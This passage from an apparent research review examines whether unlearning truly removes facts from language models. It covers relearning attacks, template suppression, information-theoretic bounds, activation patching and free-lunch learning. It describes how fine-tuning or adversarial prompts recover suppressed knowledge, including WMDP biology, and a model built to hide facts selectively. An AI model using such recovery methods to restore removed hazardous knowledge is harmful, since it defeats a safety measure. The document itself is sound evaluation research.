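The same-form set restored more names after all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set restored names within a few updates, while the same-topic set restored none, however long training continued. NPO showed the same pattern. SCRUB had suppressed the names much sooner than the other two methods, but the same-form set restored them completely. Models trained to refuse the questions or answer "I don't know" lost that behavior even faster, with nearly full recovery in a few steps.

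The same-topic set failed even though it contains the missing names. It even states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is part of what the target question asks in reverse. A reference model also failed to produce the names after training on either set, so this training didn't teach the answers in a form the model could use. The names that returned after same-form training must have been in the weights already.

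Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) independently found in *Distance Is Not Enough* that fine-tuning on TOFU questions about other authors can revive forgotten answers. They fine-tuned unlearned models on the retain set alone and measured extraction strength, roughly how much of a forgotten answer the model can complete word for word from its beginning. For Llama-3.2-1B, extraction strength rose from 0.086 to 0.284 after gradient ascent, from 0.126 to 0.215 after NPO and from 0.105 to 0.412 after RMU. It barely changed in the reference model, from 0.064 to 0.063. The larger Llama-3.2-3B recovered much less after NPO (0.082 to 0.108) and RMU (0.054 to 0.123). The retain set covers many kinds of questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the form of the questions caused the recovery.

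The two sets in Yoon and colleagues' experiment also differ in source, not only in topic and form. The same-topic questions come from the forget set, so the model had unlearned those answers too, whereas the same-form questions come from the retain set. Both sets are about invented authors, so the same-form set isn't completely unrelated to the target. A third set, with questions about other authors' awards or parents, would show how much recovery comes from retain data in general. The table's percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests there were ten target questions. If so, the gap between 70% and 80% is a single name, but the gap between 0% and 70% is large enough to take seriously.

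### Suppressing the sentence and leaving the name

Why would asking for other people's names bring back Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti? Yoon and colleagues divide each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, which is the name. The probability of the whole answer is then

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) = p(\text{template}\mid\text{question})\times p(\text{name}\mid\text{question, template})$$

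Unlearning can make the full answer unlikely by lowering the probability of either the template or the name that follows it. The template is easier to suppress because the forget set repeats it for many authors, whereas any particular name appears in far fewer examples. Suppose the template's probability falls to 0.001 while the name's probability after the template stays at 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of only 0.0009, although the model retains the name. If training on other authors raises the template's probability back to 0.95, the probability of the full answer rises to about 0.86.

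NPO could even help preserve the name in this situation. Its gradient shrinks as the whole answer becomes improbable, so once the template's probability has collapsed, NPO barely lowers the probability of the name.

To check whether unlearning suppresses the template more than the keywords, Yoon and colleagues computed a loss ratio, the average prediction loss on template tokens divided by the average loss on keyword tokens. A ratio near 1 means that both are about equally suppressed. If template tokens had a probability of about 1% each and keyword tokens 50%, for example, the losses would be 4.6 and 0.7, and the ratio about 6.6. In their experiments, the ratio rose steadily during unlearning and fell again during same-form training.

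They also found that, in the unlearned model, the gradient on the target questions was much closer in direction to the gradient on the same-form set than to the gradient on the same-topic set. This fits the explanation but supports it less than it seems to. If most of the loss on the target answers now comes from the template, the target gradient will mainly push toward repairing the template, and the gradient on any text with the same template will point in a similar direction.

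The most convincing evidence comes from a test that changes no weights. The researchers gave the unlearned model the target question and the beginning of the answer, up to the word before the name. The model supplied the right name in about 90% of cases at every stage of unlearning they tested. The added words only repeated details from the question, so the name had to come from the model. This resembles shallow safety alignment, in which training also changes mainly how an answer begins.

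### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning attacks the template because every question has the same form, varying the questions should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in different styles. In one rewrite, someone born in Kuwait City became a known author, and the question is whether the reader knows who. The researchers discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The average similarity to the same-form set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

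After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased forget set, same-form training no longer brought back any names, though it still did when the original forget set was used. The loss ratio settled near 1 instead of climbing. Supplying the beginning of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none at later steps. Paraphrases from the much smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

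The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model forgot the names in fewer steps with the paraphrased questions. By step 50, it had therefore trained further past the point of forgetting, and Hu and colleagues had found that longer unlearning makes recovery harder. But general damage probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model trained on paraphrases kept more of its other knowledge, with an average retain-set score of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original questions.

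Yoon and colleagues reworded only the questions, which makes the result more puzzling. The answers in their examples still contain phrases like "The full name of the author", so gradient ascent should still have had a repeated template to suppress. They argue that uniform questions and uniform answers reinforce each other, and that varying the questions is enough to prevent this. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how varying the questions has that effect.

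The important change may instead be in how the model processes the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from certain key words in the prompt. Emphasizing those words recovered about twice as much forgotten knowledge as sampling answers at random. Rewording the answers but not the questions would help distinguish this explanation from the template account.

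### Facts without a fixed wording

TOFU is an extreme case because many of its questions and answers have nearly the same wording. Real facts appear in pretraining data in newspaper articles, tables, jokes and arguments, so there may be no single template to suppress and no obvious set of sentences that would undo the suppression.

Unlearning real facts also depends on wording. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested knowledge of 200 famous people. Training the model to refuse questions about them lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% for ordinary questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% for multiple choice. Gradient ascent on plain text lowered it by 49% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% for multiple choice. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a model had to unlearn the Challenger disaster, and its behavior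 on harmless questions depended on whether "Challenger" was capitalized.

These results show that suppression can be tied to a form, but they don't show that it falls on the template. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for facts about real people. Unlearning changed the model's predictions most at the tokens that carry the fact, such as the title of a novel, and much less at the ordinary words around them. The results may differ from those on TOFU because varied answers don't have a common template to absorb most of the training. The TOFU study also measured the loss on the correct tokens rather than the shift in the model's predictions, so the two studies may disagree less than it appears.

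Yoon and colleagues ran two tests on knowledge from pretraining. In the first, they used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter trivia and tested it on ten questions of similar form. Training on a long description of Harry and his friends had little effect, although the description at least partly answers five of the questions. Training on matching questions about other stories, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", raised the scores greatly, sometimes above those of the original model.

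Recovered knowledge alone can't explain scores above the original model's. GPT-4o graded how well each response answered the question, and the original was a pretrained model that hadn't been trained to answer questions, so some of the gain probably came from practice at answering. Giving the original model the same training would show how much. Some questions, such as what the series' "ultimate message" is, are also easy to answer plausibly without remembering much about the books.

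For the second test, the researchers took sentences from a biochemistry article in the WMDP forget set and replaced the important terms with irrelevant ones, so that an enzyme belonged to a family of "stalactites". After about 24 steps of training on this text, Zephyr did nearly as well as the original model on five questions about the article. Training on questions and answers in the test format but with unrelated content had a much weaker effect, which counts against the idea that the model only needed practice with the format.

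However, the altered sentences still name the enzyme ACE and keep phrases such as "widely expressed", so they share part of the subject with the forgotten article. The matching questions don't mention ACE. The stronger recovery could come from those remaining terms as easily as from the sentence structure.

A close match in form isn't always necessary either. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned BBC news articles and was then fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset to repair its ability to answer questions. Its MMLU accuracy recovered, and so did its knowledge of the news. General instructions resemble questions about the news only in that an answer follows a request. Mathematics problems resemble the biology papers used for RMU even less, and because RMU acts on a layer's activations, there is no particular reason to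 expect it to target an answer template.

The template account is therefore most convincing when the method lowers the probability of text and the forgotten facts all have nearly the same wording. Paraphrasing the forget set is a sensible precaution in such cases. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that unlearning one example has very little effect on similar ones, so it may be hard to find enough of the wordings of a fact from pretraining.

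## How can a released fact be told from a retaught one?

If a fact returns after training on data that couldn't have supplied it, the unlearned weights must still have contained it. Information theory makes this argument exact and helps identify where it fails, such as when the answer can be guessed from other information in the weights.

### A limit on how much can return

Let Y be the answers that unlearning should have removed, W the unlearned weights, D the new data, and W′ the weights after fine-tuning. The mutual information between Y and W is

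$$I(Y;W) = H(Y) - H(Y|W)$$

Here H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures in bits how uncertain the answers are to someone who hasn't seen the weights, and H(Y|W) is the average uncertainty left after they see them. A question with four equally likely answers has an entropy of 2 bits. The weights contain 2 bits about the answer if they determine it, and none if they leave all four answers equally likely.

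Under Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning fully removes an answer only if the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights is exactly zero. This treats the answer as uncertain even when it is known, so they imagine that the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the developer had trained a model on texts with that year and then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the final weights wouldn't differ in any predictable way from the ones we have now.

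Fine-tuning computes W′ from W, D and some random choices, such as the order of the examples, that have nothing to do with the answers. Someone who already has W and D therefore learns nothing more about Y from W′, so I(Y;W′|W,D) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information lets us split the total in two ways:

$$I(Y;W,D,W') = I(Y;W,D) + I(Y;W'|W,D) = I(Y;W') + I(Y;W,D|W')$$

In the first split, the last term is zero. In the second, the last term can't be negative. It follows that I(Y;W′) is at most I(Y;W,D), and applying the chain rule to I(Y;W,D) gives

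$$I(Y;W') \le I(Y;W) + I(Y;D|W)$$

The first term on the right is what unlearning left in the weights, and the second is what the new data added. When D is independent of the pair (Y, W), the second term is zero, so anything that returns must already have been in the weights.

The words "taken together" are necessary. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no, and somebody tosses a coin, with heads standing for yes and tails for no, and records in the weights only whether the coin agrees with the answer. Neither the weights alone nor a dataset containing only the result of the toss helps answer the question, but anyone who has both can work it out. I(Y;W) and I(Y;D) are both zero, while I(Y;D|W) is one bit. Such a dependence is far-fetched for mathematics problems that played no part in the unlearning, but less so for a retain set, which helped to shape the weights.

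The bound limits how much information can return, but places no limit on how much training that takes. If the weights contain every answer, the model might produce them after five training steps or five million, and I(Y;W) would be the same in both cases. The model might also never produce them if the fine-tuning doesn't change whatever is blocking them.

### The biology scores in bits

For a multiple-choice test, a model's accuracy gives a minimum for the information in its weights. Suppose the four answers to each question are equally likely, and the model is right with probability p. Someone who sees only the model's choice is uncertain about two things: whether the choice is right, and if it is wrong, which of the other three answers is correct. The first uncertainty is at most

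$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the second is at most log₂3 bits, but arises only with probability 1 − p. Subtracting both from the original 2 bits gives a form of Fano's inequality:

$$I \ge 2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

The small project report described earlier, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found that the Llama model unlearned with RMU scored 28.1% on the WMDP biology questions before training on GSM8K and 69.5% afterwards. It also raised doubts about how many of the new answers the model could explain. At 28.1%, H(p) is about 0.857 and the last term is about 1.140, so the minimum is about 0.004 bits per question. At 69.5%, the two terms are about 0.887 and 0.483, so the minimum is about 0.63 bits. The original Llama scored 73.2%, for which the minimum is 0.74 bits.

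The 0.004 bits are a very loose lower bound on what the weights contained before the GSM8K training. If GSM8K supplied nothing about the answers, the bound from the last section implies that the RMU weights already contained at least 0.63 bits per question when the model was still scoring close to chance. If the answers to different questions are independent, that is about 800 bits, or 100 bytes, for the whole test. GSM8K is much larger than that, but its subject matter rules it out as the source.

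The assumption that all four answers are equally likely is doing a lot of work here, because it isn't true for anyone who knows some biology. Suppose that general biology is enough to rule out two of the four choices on every question, and that the other two are equally plausible. A student with this knowledge would get 50% right without knowing a single one of the removed facts. Only one bit per question would remain uncertain. If the model also chooses between those two answers, an accuracy of 69.5% implies only

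$$1 - H(0.695) \approx 0.11$$

bits of more specific knowledge, less than a fifth of the earlier figure.

Some of what returned may therefore be ordinary biology that unlearning was never supposed to remove. RMU does seem to suppress such knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that unlearning biology with RMU cut accuracy by 51% on harmless questions close to the forgotten subject, but lowered MMLU scores by only about 1%.

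### Facts that are hard to guess

The best way to deal with guessing is to choose facts that nobody could guess. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition of removal to questions about such facts. For example, a rough sense of history is enough to rule out implausible dates for the founding of the World Health Organization, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

They also wanted fine-tuning data that would be good at undoing the unlearning, because a failed attack doesn't reveal much. So they used part of the forget set itself. They collected 785 facts that should not help anyone work out the others, split them at random into five groups of 157, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had only trained the model not to output this kind of fact, retraining on 628 of them might lead it to output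 the remaining 157 again as well. The retraining could not teach the model those 157 facts, provided that they really were independent of the others.

Deeb and Roger took several steps to make the retraining questions independent of the test questions. For dangerous knowledge, they started with 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed questions that tested a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, and then any question too similar to another, which left 785. A second dataset asked for the years of major twentieth-century events, with wrong answers only a few years away from the right one. For example, the choices for when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain were 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. A third used MMLU questions, with the retraining and test questions from different groups of subjects.

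The researchers ran most experiments on Llama-3-8B, using three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers to each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a change affecting the facts in only one format would not count as removal.

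They measured success by a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the 157 test questions. The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with multiple choice should help both models. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought most of the years back. The need to preserve other abilities therefore can't explain why RMU failed to remove them.

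A recovery rate divides the retrained model's accuracy by the original's without subtracting what guessing would give, so it overstates the share of lost knowledge that returned. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 70%. If guessing would give 25%, the retrained model has regained 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 31%.

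The fourth dataset paired random names with random years of birth. No model could know these pairings from pretraining, so the researchers first taught them by fine-tuning. After unlearning with RMU, most of the birth years came back. When the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, hardly better than guessing.

Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check independence directly. They retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays on four of the groups, and its best accuracy on the fifth was 31.2%, or 49 of 157 questions. Guessing would get 39 right on average. Their standard procedure tries six learning rates and tests after each of six epochs, so the best of the 36 results would often be about this high by luck. Choosing the best result by looking at the answers can supply up to log₂36, or about 5, bits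 of information about them. This is too little to explain a large recovery on questions with 314 bits of uncertainty in total, but it can raise a guessing model's accuracy by several percentage points.

The low recovery for birthdays came from a corrected version of the experiment. In the first version, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the facts after unlearning. The researchers found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and fixing it reversed the result for two of the three methods. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates should matter so much, but their effect is a good reason to test independence with a reference model even when a dataset looks clean.

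Facts learned in fine-tuning do not always stay forgotten. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, most of the invented authors' names learned this way came back. Deeb and Roger suggest that fine-tuning may change a model only superficially and so be easier to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of facts learned in fine-tuning and leave the question open.

Of the three datasets that test knowledge from pretraining, the one on years gives the clearest evidence. On MMLU and WMDP, a model can sometimes use general knowledge to eliminate choices, and no reference model was available to show how many questions it could answer correctly that way. General knowledge is much less useful for choosing between close years, such as 1973 and 1975.

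### Deliberately hidden facts

It makes sense to try a test for hidden knowledge on a model that certainly has the knowledge before relying on the test. Deeb and Roger built such a model using the birthdays. They froze the second half of the network's layers and trained the first half until the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference on the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays.

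Unlearning did not change the first half of the model, so the model still contained the birthdays. Anyone could have recovered them by putting back the original second half, which the birthday training had not changed.

To make the hiding as selective as possible, the researchers used other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the model couldn't score well by suppressing every birthday. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

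The test can therefore detect facts that a model hides selectively. Deeb and Roger are cautious about how far this applies to unlearning that was not deliberately set up to hide facts, where whatever blocks the facts might be spread across the network. They also tried their test on RepNoise, a method meant to make later fine-tuning less effective. With a wide enough search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

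### When nothing comes back

Fine-tuning can't recover facts the model has lost, but it can easily fail to recover facts the model still contains. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides every fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on 628 facts would remove 628 separate obstructions and leave the other 157 in place. The test would recover none of those 157 facts, even though the model still contained all of them.

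A model can also fail to recover because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacked three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had damaged throughout. The attack raised their accuracy on the forget set by at most 1.2 percentage points and left them broken. Like the IDK-AP model, they may have kept facts that they could no longer use.

Weak attacks can also lead to the wrong conclusion. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* used adversarial prompts to try to recover unlearned knowledge from models. Under these prompts, a variant of NPO reached 60.09% accuracy but RMU reached only 28.12%, which the study interprets as robust erasure. Yet RMU models regain the most when fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can change whatever obstruction is in the weights, which a prompt can't do. The low accuracy is good evidence that RMU is hard to bypass with prompts, but it shouldn't count as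 evidence of erasure.

### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

The other way to rule out reteaching is to give the same data to a reference model. The chain rule shows why this works. The information that fine-tuning has available can also be written as

$$I(Y;W,D) = I(Y;D) + I(Y;W|D)$$

where the first term is what the data supply on their own and the second is what the unlearned weights add. Fine-tuning a reference model on D gives an estimate of the first term. If the unlearned model regains much more than the reference model learns from the same training, the rest must have come from its weights. The comparison also takes care of guessing, since a good reference model has the same general knowledge and practice with the test format.

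Fine-tuning a reference model gives only an estimate of what the data teach, because one run may miss information that the data contain. The reference model should also match the unlearned model as closely as possible in everything except the removed content. Training a large language model for this purpose is usually too expensive.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided the expense of training large models by using small image classifiers. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained a network on all the images, then had it unlearn 500 airplane images. For the reference model, they trained a network from the same random starting weights on the other 49,500 images.

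The researchers built the forget set from the most unusual airplane photographs. A classifier can recognize a typical airplane photograph it has never seen because it has seen many like it, just as a model can guess a fact from general knowledge. When the forget set consisted of typical or randomly chosen images, the reference model got nearly all of them right, so there was almost nothing to recover that it didn't already have. It recognized slightly fewer than half of the unusual ones.

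Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breakers, lowered accuracy on these images to around 50%, close to the reference model's. Circuit breakers resembles RMU in that it changes activations on the forget set. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for ten epochs on the retain set alone. The unlearned networks' accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the reference model's did not change.

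The retain set contained none of the forgotten images, and the reference model received the same training on it, so the labels must have come from the unlearned weights. The result was similar when the researchers chose 500 unusual images from all ten classes instead of only airplanes. It also held for CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

The evidence from Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, is weaker. SCRUB's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the reference model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had not forgotten much before fine-tuning, so there was less to recover. Its gap over the reference model still shows that it retained information from the images it was meant to forget.

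An ordinary privacy test would not have detected this. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. A simple attack of this kind was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference model, compared with 50% for random guessing. By this measure, SCRUB had forgotten the airplanes at least as well as a network never trained on them.

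Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with test images, which the networks had never trained on. Accuracy on the forgotten images still rose, but less than with the retain set. One possible reason is that the retain images had helped to determine the weights, so, as in the coin example, the two together may contain information about the forgotten images that neither contains alone. Another is that the retain images may be better at steering the network back toward its earlier state. Either way, the weights had to contain information about the forgotten images, but the difference is a reason to prefer new data when testing what the weights contain by themselves.

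Recovery tended to be smaller for methods that moved the weights further from the original model. In one method designed to do this, the researchers added random noise to every weight and then repaired the network by training it on the retain set. After 100 epochs of repair, the network recognized 45.8% of the forgotten airplanes. Further training on the retain set raised this to 58.6%, compared with nearly 100% for SCRUB. This is still above the reference model's score, so the noise may not have removed everything. The network also lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

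Siddiqui and colleagues studied images rather than facts, and recognizing an unusual airplane is much simpler than explaining how a virus spreads. They see using images as an advantage because it is clear which training examples the model should forget and what perfect forgetting would look like. Their well-controlled experiments establish that release can happen on a large scale in a neural network, but not how much of a particular gain on WMDP is release.

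The August 2026 project doesn't settle that either. It compared its unlearned models with the original Llama after the same training on GSM8K. The original Llama gives an upper limit for recovery but can't replace a reference model. The closest available substitutes are models whose developers kept dangerous material out of pretraining.

### Storage and retrieval

Researchers can also look for the removed facts inside the model. This requires some idea of where a language model keeps them. Each layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A common view is that the MLPs store most of the facts. In simplified form, the output of an MLP is

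$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The value vectors vᵢ are weights that stay the same for every input text, and researchers think of them as the stored content. The coefficients mᵢ depend on the text and set how much each vector contributes. A model could lose a fact because its value vectors have changed, or because the coefficients no longer give them enough weight.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which of these happens. They used gradient difference and DPO to make Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, an open model with published training data, each unlearn ten well-known subjects, such as Harry Potter, Star Wars or the Olympic Games. For every subject they trained on 6,000 passages from pretraining data, so that the unlearning would cover the kind of text the models had learned from.

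They then put back parts of the original model, five neighboring layers at a time, and measured how much closer the output came to the original. If z stands for the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, the knowledge recovery score is

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}},\,z_{\text{original}})}{\text{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}},\,z_{\text{original}})}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. A score of 1 means that the output matches the original model's, and a score of 0 means that the restoration made no difference.

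Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers brought the score to 0.8 or more. Restoring attention brought it above 0.3 in the middle layers and above 0.4 in later ones, but much of that effect was indirect, because changes in attention alter the input to later MLPs and therefore their coefficients. When the researchers held the coefficients fixed, restoring attention gave only about 0.08 for Llama and 0.2 for OLMo. Restoring the coefficients in the last layers still gave 0.8 or more when everything else was held fixed.

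Hong and colleagues conclude that this kind of unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge and leaves the stored knowledge essentially intact. This is probably right in direction, but it is easy to read too much into the high scores. The restored coefficients come from the original model, and copying them so close to the output supplies much of the answer, as it did in Guo and colleagues' patching experiment, so in terms of the bound, the patch itself is new data about Y.

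The experiment shows that the value vectors in the last layers still work when they receive the right coefficients. It can't show the same for earlier layers, where the model may have originally retrieved the fact. The near-zero score for value vectors is also ambiguous. If unlearning had changed both the vectors and the coefficients, restoring only the vectors might achieve little because the coefficients would still be wrong.

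In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) avoid the problem by copying activations in the other direction, from the unlearned model into the original one. The original model can still decode the fact if the copied activations contain it. They do the same with a reference model, so their measure includes the control that the 2024 experiment lacked.

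They give the original model a question and its answer, and copy in another model's activations at one layer, at the positions where the model predicts the words of the answer. They record how far the log-probability of those words falls. Call the fall Δ_ref(ℓ) when the activations at layer ℓ come from the reference model, and Δ_unl(ℓ) when they come from the unlearned model. The unlearning depth score is

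$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_{\text{ref}}(\ell)\,\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\,\Delta_{\text{unl}}(\ell)/\Delta_{\text{ref}}(\ell)\right)\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_{\text{ref}}(\ell)}$$

over the layers where Δ_ref is more than 0.05. Suppose that at some layer the reference model's activations lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5. That layer then counts as 25% erased. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means that the unlearned model is no more helpful than one that never learned it.

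Lee and colleagues tested the score on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. It separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not very accurately, and the best threshold was 0.77. They then scored eight unlearning methods, each with the settings that did best on ordinary measures. Six fell below the threshold. Gradient difference scored 0.515, NPO 0.619, RMU 0.667, and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" 0.251.

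For one model that had learned to say "I don't know", the score was 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.025 on people's names and 0.038 on book titles. Lee and colleagues think the scores differ because "I don't know" partly negates a yes or no but is unrelated to a novelist's name. For most facts, the model had learned a new reply but still had the old answer.

Some other methods of inspecting a model's internals would have missed this. For another model, trained to avoid the answer "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while the unlearning depth score was 0.209. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the activations enough to make the lens, which decodes every layer in the same way, unreliable, but the original model's later layers could still decode them.

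These results make the contrast between storage and retrieval less sharp than the 2024 experiment suggested. NPO and RMU left much of the knowledge readable, but their scores are well above zero, so they changed more than the last step of retrieval. In addition, the TOFU facts were learned in fine-tuning and may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

The method can still rank unlearned models without a reference model. Lee and colleagues left out the reference step for 150 unlearned models and got almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But without a reference model, which is usually unavailable for facts from pretraining, nobody can tell how close the best unlearned model has come to complete removal.

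## Why would learning one thing bring back another?

A neural network stores each fact across many weights that it also uses for other facts, so training that repairs the weights for one fact can also help another. Researchers saw this in small networks in the 1980s. Later work showed that the same kind of training can also do harm, depending on how the forgetting changed the weights.

### From random patterns to French and unicycling

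In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network to match 100 random strings of ten binary digits with other random strings. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 improved almost as fast at first. Retraining on only ten old pairs also helped the other 90. No rule connected the pairs, so the network couldn't have inferred one from another.

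Hinton and Plaut compare this to correcting a blurred photograph. If a camera goes out of focus after photographing a computer screen, a second photograph of the same screen shows the effect of the blur. The correction that sharpens it will also sharpen blurred photographs of other screens. Similarly, a few old pairs show how the weights have changed since the network learned all 100. Each connection in their network had an extra weight that held the correction until it faded, so the new pairs came back afterwards.

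Old items could also improve if the pairs followed a common rule. Retraining on some pairs would teach the network the rule, and the rest would improve even if the network had never learned them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call this generalization, and use "recovery" only for improvement that depends on the original learning. Their distinction is close to the one between reteaching and release.

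The effect may exist in people too. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) describes an experiment, published by Stone, Hunkin and Hornby in 2001, in which people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After they had partly forgotten the layout, they relearned some of the positions, and their memory of the others improved. However, *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) notes that showing people part of a list they have learned can make them recall fewer of the remaining items.

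Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, retrained a damaged network on new material instead of old. The title is a joke about unicycling improving your French if both used the same neurons. They trained a network on 100 random pairs, disturbed its weights by either training on five other pairs or adding random noise of about the same size, and then trained it on five pairs it had never seen. After one pass through the new pairs, memory of the original 100 had improved in 63.4% of 380 runs when the damage came from training, and in 65.3% when it came from noise. The share dropped below half after the fifth pass with training damage, but stayed above half for all 50 passes with noise.

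The proposed explanation is geometric. Forgetting moves the weights a distance r away from the point where the network knew the old pairs. New training moves them toward a different point, a distance d from the old one. If forgetting moved the weights in a random direction, the first step of new training is more likely than not to bring them closer to the old point. When d is ten times r, this happens for about 53% of directions in a network with two weights, and for more than 99.9% in a network with 1,000.

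Even when improvement is very likely, it can be tiny. In a network with many weights, the two directions are usually almost perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, the path comes no closer to the old point than 0.995r before it moves away again. Harvey and Stone counted how often memory improved, but did not report by how much. They also mention Hinton's suggestion that the new training might only make the outputs less extreme, which can reduce the average error without restoring any memory.

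### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a network has two weights, w, and its output for an input x is w·x. It learns two associations, A and B, whose input vectors, a and b, have length 1 and an angle θ between them. The two targets are independent random numbers with mean zero, so knowing B's target doesn't help predict A's. Two weights are enough to fit both targets exactly.

Forgetting then changes the weights by v, which produces errors of e_A = a·v and e_B = b·v. Gradient descent on B alone moves the weights along b until B is right again. This also changes the output for A, whose new error is

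$$e_A' = e_A - e_B\cos\theta$$

Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e_A'^2] = \mathbb{E}[e_A^2] - 2\cos\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e_A e_B] + \cos^2\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e_B^2]$$

The last term can't be negative, so relearning B helps A on average only if the middle term is large enough. When the angle is below 90°, this can happen only if the two errors tend to have the same sign.

If forgetting is random drift that adds independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the expected squared errors on A and B are both σ². The average product of the errors is σ² cos θ, so they are correlated unless θ is 90°. Relearning B therefore reduces the expected squared error on A from σ² to σ² sin²θ, which is a quarter less at 60° and no change at 90°.

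Suppose a is (1, 0) and b is (0.5, 0.866), which are 60° apart, and the weights drift by (0.4, 0.2). The errors on A and B are then 0.4 and 0.373. Relearning B subtracts half of B's error from A's, which leaves 0.213. If the drift is (0.1, −0.4) instead, the errors are 0.1 and −0.296, and relearning B raises the error on A to 0.248. At this angle, relearning B reduces the error on A for about 59% of drift directions.

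B's target is useful because it reveals part of the drift. The error on B shows how far the weights moved along b, and A's output partly depends on that direction. The target helps with A only when combined with weights that still hold a blurred version of A, much as the coin toss in the earlier example was useless without the record in the weights.

Now suppose the network learns a new association C instead of B, at the same angle to A, and that the original network would have made an error on C with an expected square of g². If that error is independent of the drift, the expected squared error on A becomes

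$$\sigma^2\sin^2\theta + g^2\cos^2\theta$$

Learning C helps A exactly as much as learning B does if the original network would have got C right (g = 0). If g² is larger than σ², learning C makes A worse. The first result may partly explain why ordinary text can restore unlearned knowledge in language models. The text doesn't have to come from the original training data, as long as the original model predicted it well and unlearning made those predictions worse.

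### How far does free-lunch learning go?

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) extended this to networks with any number of weights. In their setup, a linear network with n weights and one output learns n₁ + n₂ associations, partly forgets them all, and then relearns n₂ of them perfectly. They call any resulting improvement on the other n₁ associations "free-lunch learning".

The main theorems assume that n₁ + n₂ is at most n, so the network can fit all the associations at once. They also assume that the sets of associations are independent of each other, and that forgetting adds a random change v that has no preferred direction and does not depend on the associations. All but the first theorem below also assume that the input vectors have no preferred direction.

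- Relearning improves performance on the other associations with a probability above one half.
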